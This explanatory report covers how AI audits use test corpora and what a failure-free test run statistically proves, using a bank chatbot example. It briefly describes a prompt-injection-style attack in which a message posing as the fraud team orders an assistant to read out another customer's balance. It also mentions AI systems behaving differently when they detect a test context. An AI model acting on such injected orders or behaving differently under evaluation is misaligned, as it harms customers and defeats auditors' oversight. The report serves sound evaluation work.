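# Test sets for auditing AI systems: calibrated corpora, adversarial cases and out-of-distribution scenarios

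## What an AI audit tests, and the kinds of test case it can use

An AI audit is a structured judgement of whether the evidence supports a claim about an AI system. The claim may come from the developer or a company that has bought the system, and it may concern accuracy, safety, fairness or another property. Auditors read documentation, inspect logs and interview staff, but much of their evidence comes from running the system on test cases and looking at what it does. What the audit can conclude depends largely on which cases it uses.

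People use the word "audit" loosely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines it as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards fixed beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, separates verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) from evaluation (measuring or analysing a system's properties). In the audits it proposes, a third party with deep access to non-public information does both. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, points out that many exercises labelled as AI audits lack independent oversight. Who ran a set of test cases matters little to what the cases prove, but it matters a good deal to whether readers should believe the reported results.

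### A test result and a claim

A bank uses an AI assistant in its customer-service chat. It tests the assistant on 1,000 cases compiled from last year's conversations and finds no failures. A test run in which nobody observed a failure is called a *clean pass* here. This result describes only those 1,000 cases, and the audit starts when somebody asks whether it supports a broader claim such as "the assistant is robust".

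Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and then surveyed 128 practitioners for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. They make the same distinction between tests, which supply evidence about behaviour, and the work of auditors, who judge whether that evidence is adequate for the claim and state the limits of their judgement. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), which audits what AI companions say about themselves to users, goes beyond a yes-or-no verdict and classifies each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. "Unresolved" is an underrated verdict for test sets, because a batch may contain nothing relevant to the claim. If none of the bank's 1,000 customers tried to trick the assistant, the clean pass leaves its resistance to tricks unresolved, and so would another 10,000 conversations of the same sort.

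"The assistant is robust" is also too vague to audit. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term, argue that robustness always relates two things: a target that should stay stable and a modifier that changes. A usable claim must also give the range of changes (the domain) and how much instability is acceptable (the tolerance). Owotogbe and colleagues put much the same demand in auditors' terms: name the system, the required behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark. For the bank, that might come out as follows:

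> The live version of the assistant, with its filters and account-lookup tools attached, answers correctly or hands over to a human for at least 99.5 percent of English messages with up to three typing errors.

This claim is narrow, and a test could refute it. It also covers the whole assistant, including the filters and tools around the language model, any of which can fail even when the model works correctly.

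The claim has to state the conditions because a system can perform well under one kind of change and badly under another. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from standard benchmarks without changing the right answers. The alterations were typos and spacing errors, stray characters that padded the prompt, added material such as personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrases of the question. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the worst alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

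| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

All three models have newer successors, so the sizes of the losses are dated. For an audit, the important result is that the losses vary by type of change. A test using only paraphrases would have found Llama perfectly stable, but it loses over 21 points when the input contains stray characters. A high score under ordinary conditions doesn't show that a model can handle a change, so an audit has to test the change directly. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, models with ordinary success rates from 63.8 to 98.5 percent all did substantially worse under changed conditions, and their ranking under those conditions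 did not reliably match their ordinary ranking.

However, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, analysed more than 100,000 models trained with 26 algorithms and found that a model that improves on one kind of shift tends to do better on others. This is useful to a developer choosing a training method, but less useful to an auditor, because the model under audit may be an exception. In the table, GPT-5 is steadier than Claude on padding and less steady on everything else.

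Several shifts can also occur at once, and Jeon and colleagues found that this usually reduces performance more than a single shift does, with some exceptions. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports larger drops when second-language English and typing errors occur together than when either occurs alone. The bank surely has customers whose messages combine the two, and testing typos and second-language phrasing separately would underestimate how much performance drops for them.

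### The mix of inputs in the test and in use

The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs the system meets in real use. The *test distribution* is the mix from which the test cases came. Write *f*(*x*) for the probability that the system fails on input *x*, and *Q*(*x*) for the share of *x* in some mix *Q*. The failure rate over that mix is

*R*(*Q*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) · *f*(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*.

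A random sample from the test distribution *T* estimates *R*(*T*), but the bank wants to know *R*(*D*), the rate over the deployment distribution *D*. Even if every *f*(*x*) is unchanged, the two rates will differ if *D* gives more weight than *T* to inputs the assistant handles badly. *T* may also differ from last year's traffic. If staff removed conversations that customers abandoned halfway, *T* lacks some of those most likely to be failures.

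Freiesleben and Grote cite a medical case of such a gap. A model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the eye photographs because they were taken in poor lighting.

Statisticians distinguish several ways in which two mixes can differ:

- Under *covariate shift* the inputs change while the right answer to any given input stays the same, as when more customers type on their phones and make more mistakes.
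- Under *label shift* the right answers occur in new proportions while the messages that go with each answer look as they did before, as when a wave of card theft raises the share of messages that should end in a blocked card.
- Under *concept shift* the right answer to the same input changes, as when the bank raises its overdraft fee.

Concept shift is a particular problem for a fixed corpus because it makes the stored answers wrong, so an assistant that still quotes last year's fee would pass.

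These distributions describe inputs, but a system may also respond to the setting in which an input arrives. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate measure of how a system's behaviour differs when the same task appears in a test-like context and in one that resembles ordinary use. Even a corpus that matches the deployment distribution exactly can fail to measure this difference.

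### What "calibrated" can mean

In this report, a *calibrated corpus* is a fixed set of cases whose proportions, correct answers and difficulty someone has checked against a reference. A corpus can pass one of these checks and fail the others. The term has no fixed technical meaning, and in machine learning "calibrated" more often describes a model whose stated confidence matches how often it is right.

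Auditors check proportions by comparing the corpus with real use. If 9 percent of the bank's conversations concern disputed payments, about 90 of the 1,000 cases should too.

Checking answers means asking experts whether the reference answers are right, and testing whether the *grader*, the person, program or model that decides what counts as a failure, agrees with the experts. Romanou and colleagues did something like this for their altered questions. A language model judged whether sampled questions still contained everything needed to answer them, and three expert annotators checked the model by labelling a smaller sample of the riskiest alterations. Overall, 99.8 percent of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. If the bank's grader passes polite wrong answers, a result of "no failures" reflects the grader's leniency more than the assistant's accuracy.

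Auditors can measure how difficult a test set is by running other systems on the same cases. If the bank's old keyword-matching chatbot had also scored 1,000 out of 1,000, the new assistant's pass would mean very little. The same pass would be impressive if five respectable assistants had each failed on 20 to 60 cases. These difficulty ratings hold only for the systems and wordings tested. Romanou and colleagues found that changes in wording that preserve the meaning can account for up to half of the variation in a given model's results.

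### Mirroring a population and covering the input space

Matching a population's proportions has a drawback, even though it seems like good practice. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) explain that a "representative sample" can mean either a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, or a sample that covers the population's variety whatever the proportions. Of 108 papers that introduced datasets at a major machine-learning conference in 2021, 61 percent appealed to coverage, 14 percent appealed to the miniature, and ten papers simply asserted that their data were representative.

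The two aims conflict when a group is small. Native Americans make up 0.9 percent of the California census data that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard use, so a miniature of 1,000 people would contain about nine of them.

Some invented figures show what this does to the bank's test:

| Type of conversation | Share of real use | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine requests | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Disputed payments | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
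| Accounts of customers who have died | 1% | 1 in 20 |

For the same assistant, the expected failure rate is 0.068 percent on a corpus that mirrors real use and 1.7 percent, 25 times as high, on a corpus split equally among three groups of conversations. Both rates are correct, but only the first estimates how often customers will meet a failure. However, the corpus that mirrors real use holds only ten conversations about customers who have died, and would produce half a failure among them on average. The equally split corpus holds about 333 such conversations and would produce about 17 failures among them, enough to expose a *failure mode*, which is an identifiable group of inputs on which performance falls below the required level. The auditor can also estimate the customers' rate from this corpus by weighting each group's failure rate by its real share of use, which gives 0.068 percent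 again but requires knowing those shares.

Owotogbe and colleagues say that test data should represent the intended users and operating conditions, include rare but important cases, and contain enough of each for a reliable result. A thousand cases will rarely be enough to meet all three requirements.

### Adversarial, out-of-distribution and edge cases

Auditors add other cases on purpose, and people confuse the names for them. An *adversarial case* is an input that someone chose or wrote to make the system fail. At the bank, someone might write a message posing as the fraud team and order the assistant to read out another customer's balance. A claim that the system resists such inputs needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows and can do.

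An *out-of-distribution case* is an input of a kind that is absent or rare in a named reference, such as the training data or the calibrated corpus. A question about a savings account that the bank launched in March is out of distribution for a corpus that ends in December. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) distinguishes inputs that belong to a new class from inputs that come from a new domain. The savings question belongs to a new class, while a familiar question about a lost card, asked in Welsh, comes from a new domain. The auditor has to name the reference because an input can be out of distribution for one reference but not for another. Welsh, for example, may be missing from the bank's corpus but common in the model's training data.

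An *edge case* is a legitimate but rare or extreme input at the limit of what the system is meant to handle. For example, a customer asks to transfer exactly the daily maximum at midnight, when the limit resets. The right answer depends on exactly where a boundary falls, even though transfers are routine and the customer is not attacking the system.

One input can have more than one of these labels. If a fraudster writes the fake fraud-team note in Welsh, hoping that the assistant's safeguards are weaker in that language, the message is both adversarial and out of distribution for the corpus. The labels can overlap because "adversarial" describes how a case came about, "out-of-distribution" describes how it compares with a reference, and "edge" describes where it falls relative to the system's intended use.

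How well an auditor can find such cases depends partly on access. An auditor with *black-box access* can only send inputs to the system and see the outputs, while one with *white-box access* can also examine and work with internals such as the model's weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that there are too many possible inputs for black-box testing to give a complete picture, so auditors rely on rules of thumb about which inputs are relevant and miss failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger. An auditor who cannot see the training data will also struggle to tell which inputs fall outside its distribution, and usually has to use the corpus as the reference instead.

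### What may the bank claim?

The bank's corpus mirrors last year's conversations, with no planted attacks and only the edge cases that happened to turn up. The assistant passed all 1,000. This result supports the claim that the grader found no failures in these conversations, but 1,000 passes are too few to show that the assistant fails in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Predicting that it will do as well this year assumes that customers, products and correct answers have not changed. The claim that customers cannot trick it is about messages that the corpus may not contain.

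## Statistical theory: what a clean pass on a fixed corpus proves

After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the bank wants to know how often its assistant could still be failing. Statisticians answer with an *upper bound*, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at a given confidence level (95 percent here, unless stated otherwise). The simplest bound assumes that the bank drew its cases independently and at random from the test distribution, and that the grader catches every failure. Real corpora rarely meet these conditions, and each violation raises the bound.

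### The bound after zero failures

If the assistant fails on a share *p* of the test distribution, it passes one random case with probability 1 − *p* and *n* independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean pass would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. Doctors know this as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for *n* above 30, as a check on reports of operations with no complications. For the bank's 1,000 cases the bound is 0.3 percent, which still allows 3,000 failures a day if there are a million conversations daily.

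The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 0.3 percent or more, a test of this size would find at least one failure at least 95 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 0.3 percent. That probability would also depend on what the bank believed before the test.

Reports differ in how they allocate the remaining 5 percent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact method. This form reserves half of the 5 percent for a lower limit and gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or 0.37 percent for the bank. The method also works when there are failures. With one failure in 1,000, the one-sided upper bound would be 0.47 percent.

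An upper bound is a poor forecast, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who reuse a 95 percent bound in later calculations, hoping to be conservative, may make bad decisions. It recommends stating one's prior beliefs openly, because priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. For example, if the bank starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, its average estimate after the clean pass is 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures a day. With Jeffreys' prior, another common "neutral" choice, the estimate is 0.05 percent, or 500 a day.

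The bound also holds only for the settings that the auditor tested. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one fixed prompt from one model and found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 (a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random). Because the answers are random, a case that passed once could fail on the next try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises safety evaluations for sampling only one or a few outputs per input, when even rare unsafe behaviour will occur at the scale of deployment. The bank's bound is still valid as an average over this randomness, but it doesn't show that any particular one of the 1,000 conversations would be safe if repeated.

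### How often a bad system passes

An auditor can also run the calculation the other way, by picking an unacceptable failure rate and asking how often a system that bad would still get a clean pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this false certification. (Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave.) Its probability is just (1 − *p*)^*n*:

| True failure rate | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
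| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59 percent chance of passing a 520-case corpus without a failure, and a 37 percent chance of passing the bank's 1,000 cases. It takes 2,995 cases to bring that chance below 5 percent. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, 299 cases are enough.

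### How far a clean pass should move an auditor

False certification concerns one bad rate at a time. To measure how much a clean pass should change an auditor's mind, Kaur compares two hypotheses: an elevated failure rate *p*ᵤ and an acceptable one *p*ₛ = *r* · *p*ᵤ. Kaur mostly sets *r* to 0.5, because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean pass is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

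Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

The odds of an elevated rate after the test equal the auditor's prior odds multiplied by Λ. Suppose the bank's auditor initially considers failure rates of 0.5 and 0.25 percent equally likely. After 1,000 clean cases, Λ is 0.08, and the probability of the higher rate drops from 50 to 7.5 percent. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, Λ is 0.61, and the probability drops only to 38 percent.

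To cut the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the auditor needs

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / [*p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)].

A tenfold cut takes 458 cases when the elevated rate is 1 percent, 4,602 at 0.1 percent and 46,049 at 0.01 percent. Kaur derives τ = 1/(*L* × prior odds), where releasing an unsafe system is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A regulator who sets *L* at 100 and starts from even odds needs a hundredfold cut, which takes 915 cases at 1 percent and 92,097 at 0.01 percent.

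These figures use *r* = 0.5, which is demanding because two systems whose failure rates differ only by a factor of two are hard to tell apart. If the acceptable system fails a tenth as often as the bad one, the required corpus is about 44 percent smaller. But testing for failures that are ten times rarer still takes about ten times as many cases.

The number of cases a tester can run limits how far any single result could shift the odds. Kaur calls this limit the *evidential ceiling*. With 100,000 cases and *r* = 0.5, a clean pass can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For failures rarer than that, Kaur says the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

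This boundary depends on the cases being independent and on a fixed rule for what counts as a failure. A stricter rule raises the failure rate and can make a problem detectable that was previously too rare to detect. The bank could count every conversation in which the assistant looks up another customer's account, rather than only those in which it reads out the balance. It would then have to argue that look-ups are correlated with leaks. Procedures that adapt to the system's answers can also do better than a fixed corpus, provided they separate good systems from bad ones sharply.

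The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges. It is useful because laboratories can do it before a test, when they can still change the design.

### A clean pass against a single failure

Kaur also finds that a clean pass can be stronger evidence than one observed failure when harm is common. The table converts Kaur's results for a 520-case corpus with *r* = 0.5 into the factor by which each outcome multiplies the odds of an elevated rate.

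| Elevated rate | After a clean pass | After one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
| 0.5% | × 0.27 | × 0.54 |
| 0.1% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 0.01% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |
| 0.001% | × 1.00 | × 1.99 |

The top two rows are easy to misread. A system with a 1 percent failure rate should fail about five times in 520 cases, so a single failure is fewer than expected and counts in the system's favour. A clean pass is "stronger" evidence only because it counts further in the system's favour. Only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent does a single failure count against the system while a clean pass counts more strongly for it. For example, at 0.2 percent, a clean pass multiplies the odds that the rate is elevated by 0.59, and one failure multiplies them by 1.19.

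When failures are rare, the comparison reverses. Both hypotheses predict a clean pass, so observing one barely changes the odds that the system is unacceptable, while a single failure nearly doubles them. It can't more than double them, because an acceptable system also fails, half as often. A reproducible failure also establishes that the system can fail in that way, which a clean pass can't rule out.

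### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used evaluation suites, with 250 to 2,100 cases each. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 cases needed to keep the chance of false certification under 5 percent at a harm rate of 1 percent. None has the 2,995 needed at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. A clean pass on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. A clean pass on the largest suite gives an upper bound of one in 701.

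Comparing two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. If one model has a harm rate of 1 percent and another has a rate of 0.5 percent, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15 to 59 percent across the eight suites. An 80 percent chance would require about 3,679 prompts per model.

The audit is less informative about individual suites than it looks. Kaur took only the number of cases from each suite, and the harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice knowledge test. These limitations don't overturn the conclusion that suites of this size are adequate for harm rates of 1 in 100 and far too small for 1 in 10,000, because it depends almost entirely on the number of cases.

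### Similar cases

So far every case has counted as an independent draw. Suppose the bank had instead written 50 templates ("I lost my card in ___") and generated 20 cases from each. An assistant that handles one lost-card message will probably handle the other 19, so they add less information than 19 unrelated messages would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the bank's 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of about 345.

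It is tempting to put 345 into the formula for the upper bound, but Kaur warns against treating the result as exact. The design effect is an approximation for variances, and the better route is a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate and these rates vary around an average. Both methods are easy to run for the bank:

| Correlation ρ | Effective cases | Bound from effective cases | Beta-binomial bound |
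| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.86% | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.10% | 1.66% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.82% | 5.82% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic in the middle rows, by a factor of almost two at ρ = 0.5. The methods agree at the extremes, and with perfect correlation the bank has effectively tested only 50 independent cases. A clean pass gives no information about ρ, because there are no failures to show whether failures cluster. The bank would have to estimate ρ from an earlier version of the assistant, or from other systems that did fail on the same templates.

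Running each case several times also creates groups. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. That gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of *prompts* that can produce a bad response. Users receive individual responses, though, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 sampled responses were bad, so nobody can calculate the share of bad responses.

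### Failures that the grader misses

A clean pass means that the grader flagged nothing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which deals with language models as graders, uses the standard relation between the flagged rate and the true one:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags. If the bank's grader catches 80 percent of failures and never raises a false alarm, the flagged rate is 0.8 times the true rate. The test bounds the flagged rate at 0.3 percent, so the true rate is at most 0.3/0.8, or about 0.37 percent. False alarms hardly matter for a clean pass, because a grader that wrongly flagged even 1 percent of good answers would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of flagging none of 1,000.

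The grader's 80 percent sensitivity has to be measured. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's error rates on a calibration set with known correct verdicts and uses them to correct the reported score. If the bank's grader caught 40 of 50 known failures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 68 percent, which would raise the bound to about 0.44 percent.

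Correcting the bound works better than correcting the estimate. If the grader flags nothing and its false-alarm rate is zero, the standard correction divides zero by the grader's sensitivity, so the estimate stays at zero however poor the grader is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report an example in *Catching One in Five*, which involves an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations.

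This happened because the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded check, and nobody had connected it to the language model that graded quality. In a later set of 220 conversations, that model noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate passed all 220. The scoring scheme was also at fault. It had categories for intent, brand voice and personalisation but none for tracking the order, so the grader filed 113 of its 114 notes about mishandled carts and confirmations under "brand voice".

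This is one company's study of its own product, and a badly wired gate is an extreme case, but it shows a weakness in dividing by 0.8. A grader can catch 80 percent of failures on average and almost none of a particular kind. Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic checks did better on problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than on problems that required comparing several turns. If the 50 known failures were mostly wrong answers to simple questions, the 0.37 percent figure doesn't cover conversations in which the assistant forgets which card the customer wanted to block.

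### From the test distribution to real use

Even with a perfect grader and independent cases, a clean pass only bounds the failure rate on the test distribution. Kaur gives a short proof that this bound alone does not limit the failure rate in deployment. Suppose the system fails on exactly the inputs in some region, which the test distribution almost never reaches but which makes up nearly all of real use. The system then passes the test and fails on nearly all inputs in practice. To rule this out, the auditor needs a *linking assumption*, a stated reason to think that the two distributions, or the failure rates on them, are close.

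The gap doesn't have to be that dramatic. Suppose that 2 percent of the bank's traffic is of a kind absent from the corpus, such as questions about the new savings account, and the other 98 percent matches the corpus. The test gives no information about the 2 percent, so in the worst case the assistant fails on all of it:

0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.3%.

The bound has risen from 3,000 failures a day to about 23,000. More cases from the same source would barely lower it, because even infinitely many would leave it at 2 percent. A few hundred savings questions would lower it far more.

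A general version uses the *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of inputs. In the notation for failure rates used earlier,

*R*(*D*) − *R*(*T*) = Σ [*D*(*x*) − *T*(*x*)] · *f*(*x*).

Since *f*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the system always fails on inputs that are more common in deployment than in the test and never fails on the others. The sum is then exactly the total-variation distance, so

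*R*(*D*) ≤ *R*(*T*) + TV(*D*, *T*).

With a distance of 0.02, this again gives about 2.3 percent. The bound assumes that *f* is the same in both settings, so it doesn't cover a change in the right answers or a system that behaves differently when tested.

The distance is also hard to measure. Auditors can compare the shares of broad topics, but that comparison can only understate the distance between the full distributions. The bank's corpus could have exactly the right share of lost-card messages and still contain none from customers panicking at an airport.

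In practice, people make milder assumptions than the worst case. If the bank assumes that the assistant fails on savings questions at most ten times as often as the bound for everything else, the overall bound is 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 3, or about 0.35 percent. The difference between 0.35 and 2.3 percent comes entirely from the assumption, and the 1,000 test cases provide no evidence for it. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine random test results with information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about the failure rate.

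Public safety corpora are very different from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Whether similarity was measured by word frequencies or by a neural network's representation of meaning, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 with each other and only about 0.06 with the real queries. These scores aren't total-variation distances, so they can't be used in the bound.

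Kaur notes that the real queries in the comparison are a sample of ordinary use, which is only part of what a deployed system receives. We would expect a set of attack prompts to look different from these queries, but it might still be close to what real attackers send. To find out, researchers would need a large public collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none.

### The software-testing dispute

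Software engineers argued for decades about whether to draw tests from expected use or design them to find faults. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) compared partition testing, a respected method at the time, with the same number of tests drawn at random from expected use. In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into classes, based on the specification, the code or a programmer's concerns, and tries a few inputs from each.

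Random testing did surprisingly well when Hamlet and Taylor varied an earlier model of the problem. It was always at least 80 percent as likely as partition testing to find a failure. Partition testing was clearly better only when the tester already suspected where the failures were and built small classes of inputs around them.

The bank is in that position with accounts of customers who have died. At the invented failure rates given earlier, a corpus of 1,000 that mirrors real use would produce a clean pass half the time, while the corpus split equally among the three kinds of conversation would almost never produce one.

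Hamlet and Taylor objected mainly to the conclusions people drew when such tests found nothing. Establishing with 99 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses takes about 4.6 million clean tests drawn from expected use. One clean test in each of 100 classes shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, and choosing the classes cleverly doesn't close that gap. They were especially suspicious of release tests assembled from old debugging tests. Once developers have fixed the faults those tests exposed, passing them again provides little evidence about the faults that remain. An AI corpus built from last year's complaints has the same problem if the developers have been fixing those complaints.

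Butler and Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that tests drawn from expected use also can't confirm very low failure rates in a practical amount of time. They considered aircraft-control software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, seeing one failure would take about 10 billion hours of testing on average, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

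They then ruled out two popular ways around this. The first was to extrapolate from the rate at which debugging makes a program more reliable. For one program, the model they fitted implied that the last bug the developers needed to remove would take 340,000 years to appear. The second was to run several separately written versions and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, joint failures are extremely rare, but proving independence at that level takes as much testing as the original problem. In one experiment with 27 versions of a program, joint failures were far more common than independence predicted. Similarly, if an AI model and the filter added on top of it each miss one attack in a thousand, developers can't multiply the two rates and claim that only one in a million gets past both, because an attack that gets past the model may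 also get past the filter.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. Many AI systems are closer to this than flight software is, since a developer can run thousands of conversations in parallel. But somebody still has to grade those conversations, and Hamlet and Taylor had pointed out that large-scale random testing is impractical without an automatic way to judge the results. The bank therefore faces the problem of the grader's blind spots again.

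Several of the people in this dispute later wrote a paper together, *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998). It compares testing methods by how reliable the software is after developers have fixed what each method found, rather than by how many failures each method finds. Which method is better depends on the program. "Debug testing", the paper's term for testing that looks for faults, does better if testers have good intuitions about which failures are both likely and important. If their intuitions are slightly worse, it can do worse while appearing to succeed.

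In one of their examples, a program has one large problem that causes a failure in 1 percent of uses and five small ones that cause failures in 0.1 percent each. The developers want the total failure rate at 1 percent or lower. With six tests, debug testers have a 50 percent chance of hitting each small problem but only a 1 percent chance of hitting the large one. They find at least one problem 97 percent of the time but reach the target only 4 percent of the time. Six tests drawn from expected use find a problem only 9 percent of the time but reach the target 6 percent of the time. Frankl and colleagues call the general pattern, in which the team keeps finding and fixing bugs but users hardly notice an improvement, the "debugger's nightmare".

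When failures are extremely rare, tests drawn from expected use have almost no chance of finding anything to fix, so only deliberately searching for failures has some chance of improving the software. But Frankl and colleagues say that even a successful search can't demonstrate the resulting reliability, because the chance of hitting a failure during the search has no fixed relation to the chance of hitting one in use.

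They assume in their models that testers notice every failure and that every fix works, which favours both sides. They also measure a problem's importance only by how often it occurs, though they note that the analysis could be repeated for each level of severity. The bank would need to do that, because reading out another customer's balance would count the same in the assistant's overall failure rate as getting a branch's opening hours wrong.

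## Statistical theory: what follows when the auditor hunts for failures

When a test corpus mirrors real use, an auditor finds failures about as often as customers encounter them. An auditor who wants to find more can use *adaptive testing*, which means using earlier results to choose the next case and decide when to stop. For example, an auditor testing a customer service assistant might try a few disputed payments, notice that the assistant mishandles refunds in foreign currencies, try more of those, and stop once the pattern is clear.

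If the auditor confirms that the assistant read out another customer's balance, the claim that it never does so is false, however the auditor found the case. If the auditor finds nothing, the assistant may be sound or the auditor may have looked in the wrong places, so the result supports a claim of robustness only if the search was good enough to have found a flaw.

### What a hunt does to ordinary statistics

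An auditor can't estimate an average failure rate from cases chosen for their difficulty. If the bank's auditor tested only cases about the accounts of customers who have died, the assistant would fail about 5 percent of the time, over 70 times the rate that customers experience. Weighting each group of cases by its share of real use can correct this only if the auditor drew the cases at random within each group, which auditors following a hunch rarely do.

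The decision to stop testing can distort the estimated failure rate even within one group. Suppose the auditor tests accounts of customers who have died until the first failure, then estimates the failure rate as one divided by the number of cases tested. If the true rate is 5 percent, the estimate averages 15.8 percent, because a failure on the first case gives an estimate of 100 percent.

Significance tests have a related problem. The tester tries to reject a claim called the *null hypothesis*. The test calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null is true. Rejecting the null whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less keeps false alarms to 5 percent, provided that the tester fixed the number of cases in advance. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, explain that if researchers instead check the p-value as the data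 come in and stop once it is low enough, most common tests will eventually reject a true null if the researchers keep collecting data. Suppose the assistant answers exactly 90 percent of a group of messages correctly, and the auditor tests the null that it gets at least 90 percent right. Checking after every case gives a 9 percent chance of a false alarm within the first 20 cases, and the chance keeps rising after that.

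Bayesian methods avoid part of this problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes stopping rules for language-model evaluations, notes that a Bayesian's updated beliefs depend on the data and the prior, not on the reason for stopping. The paper also warns that choosing test items adaptively may undermine its method, so a Bayesian auditor can stop at any point but still has to account for how the test items were chosen.

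### The model's null and the auditor's null

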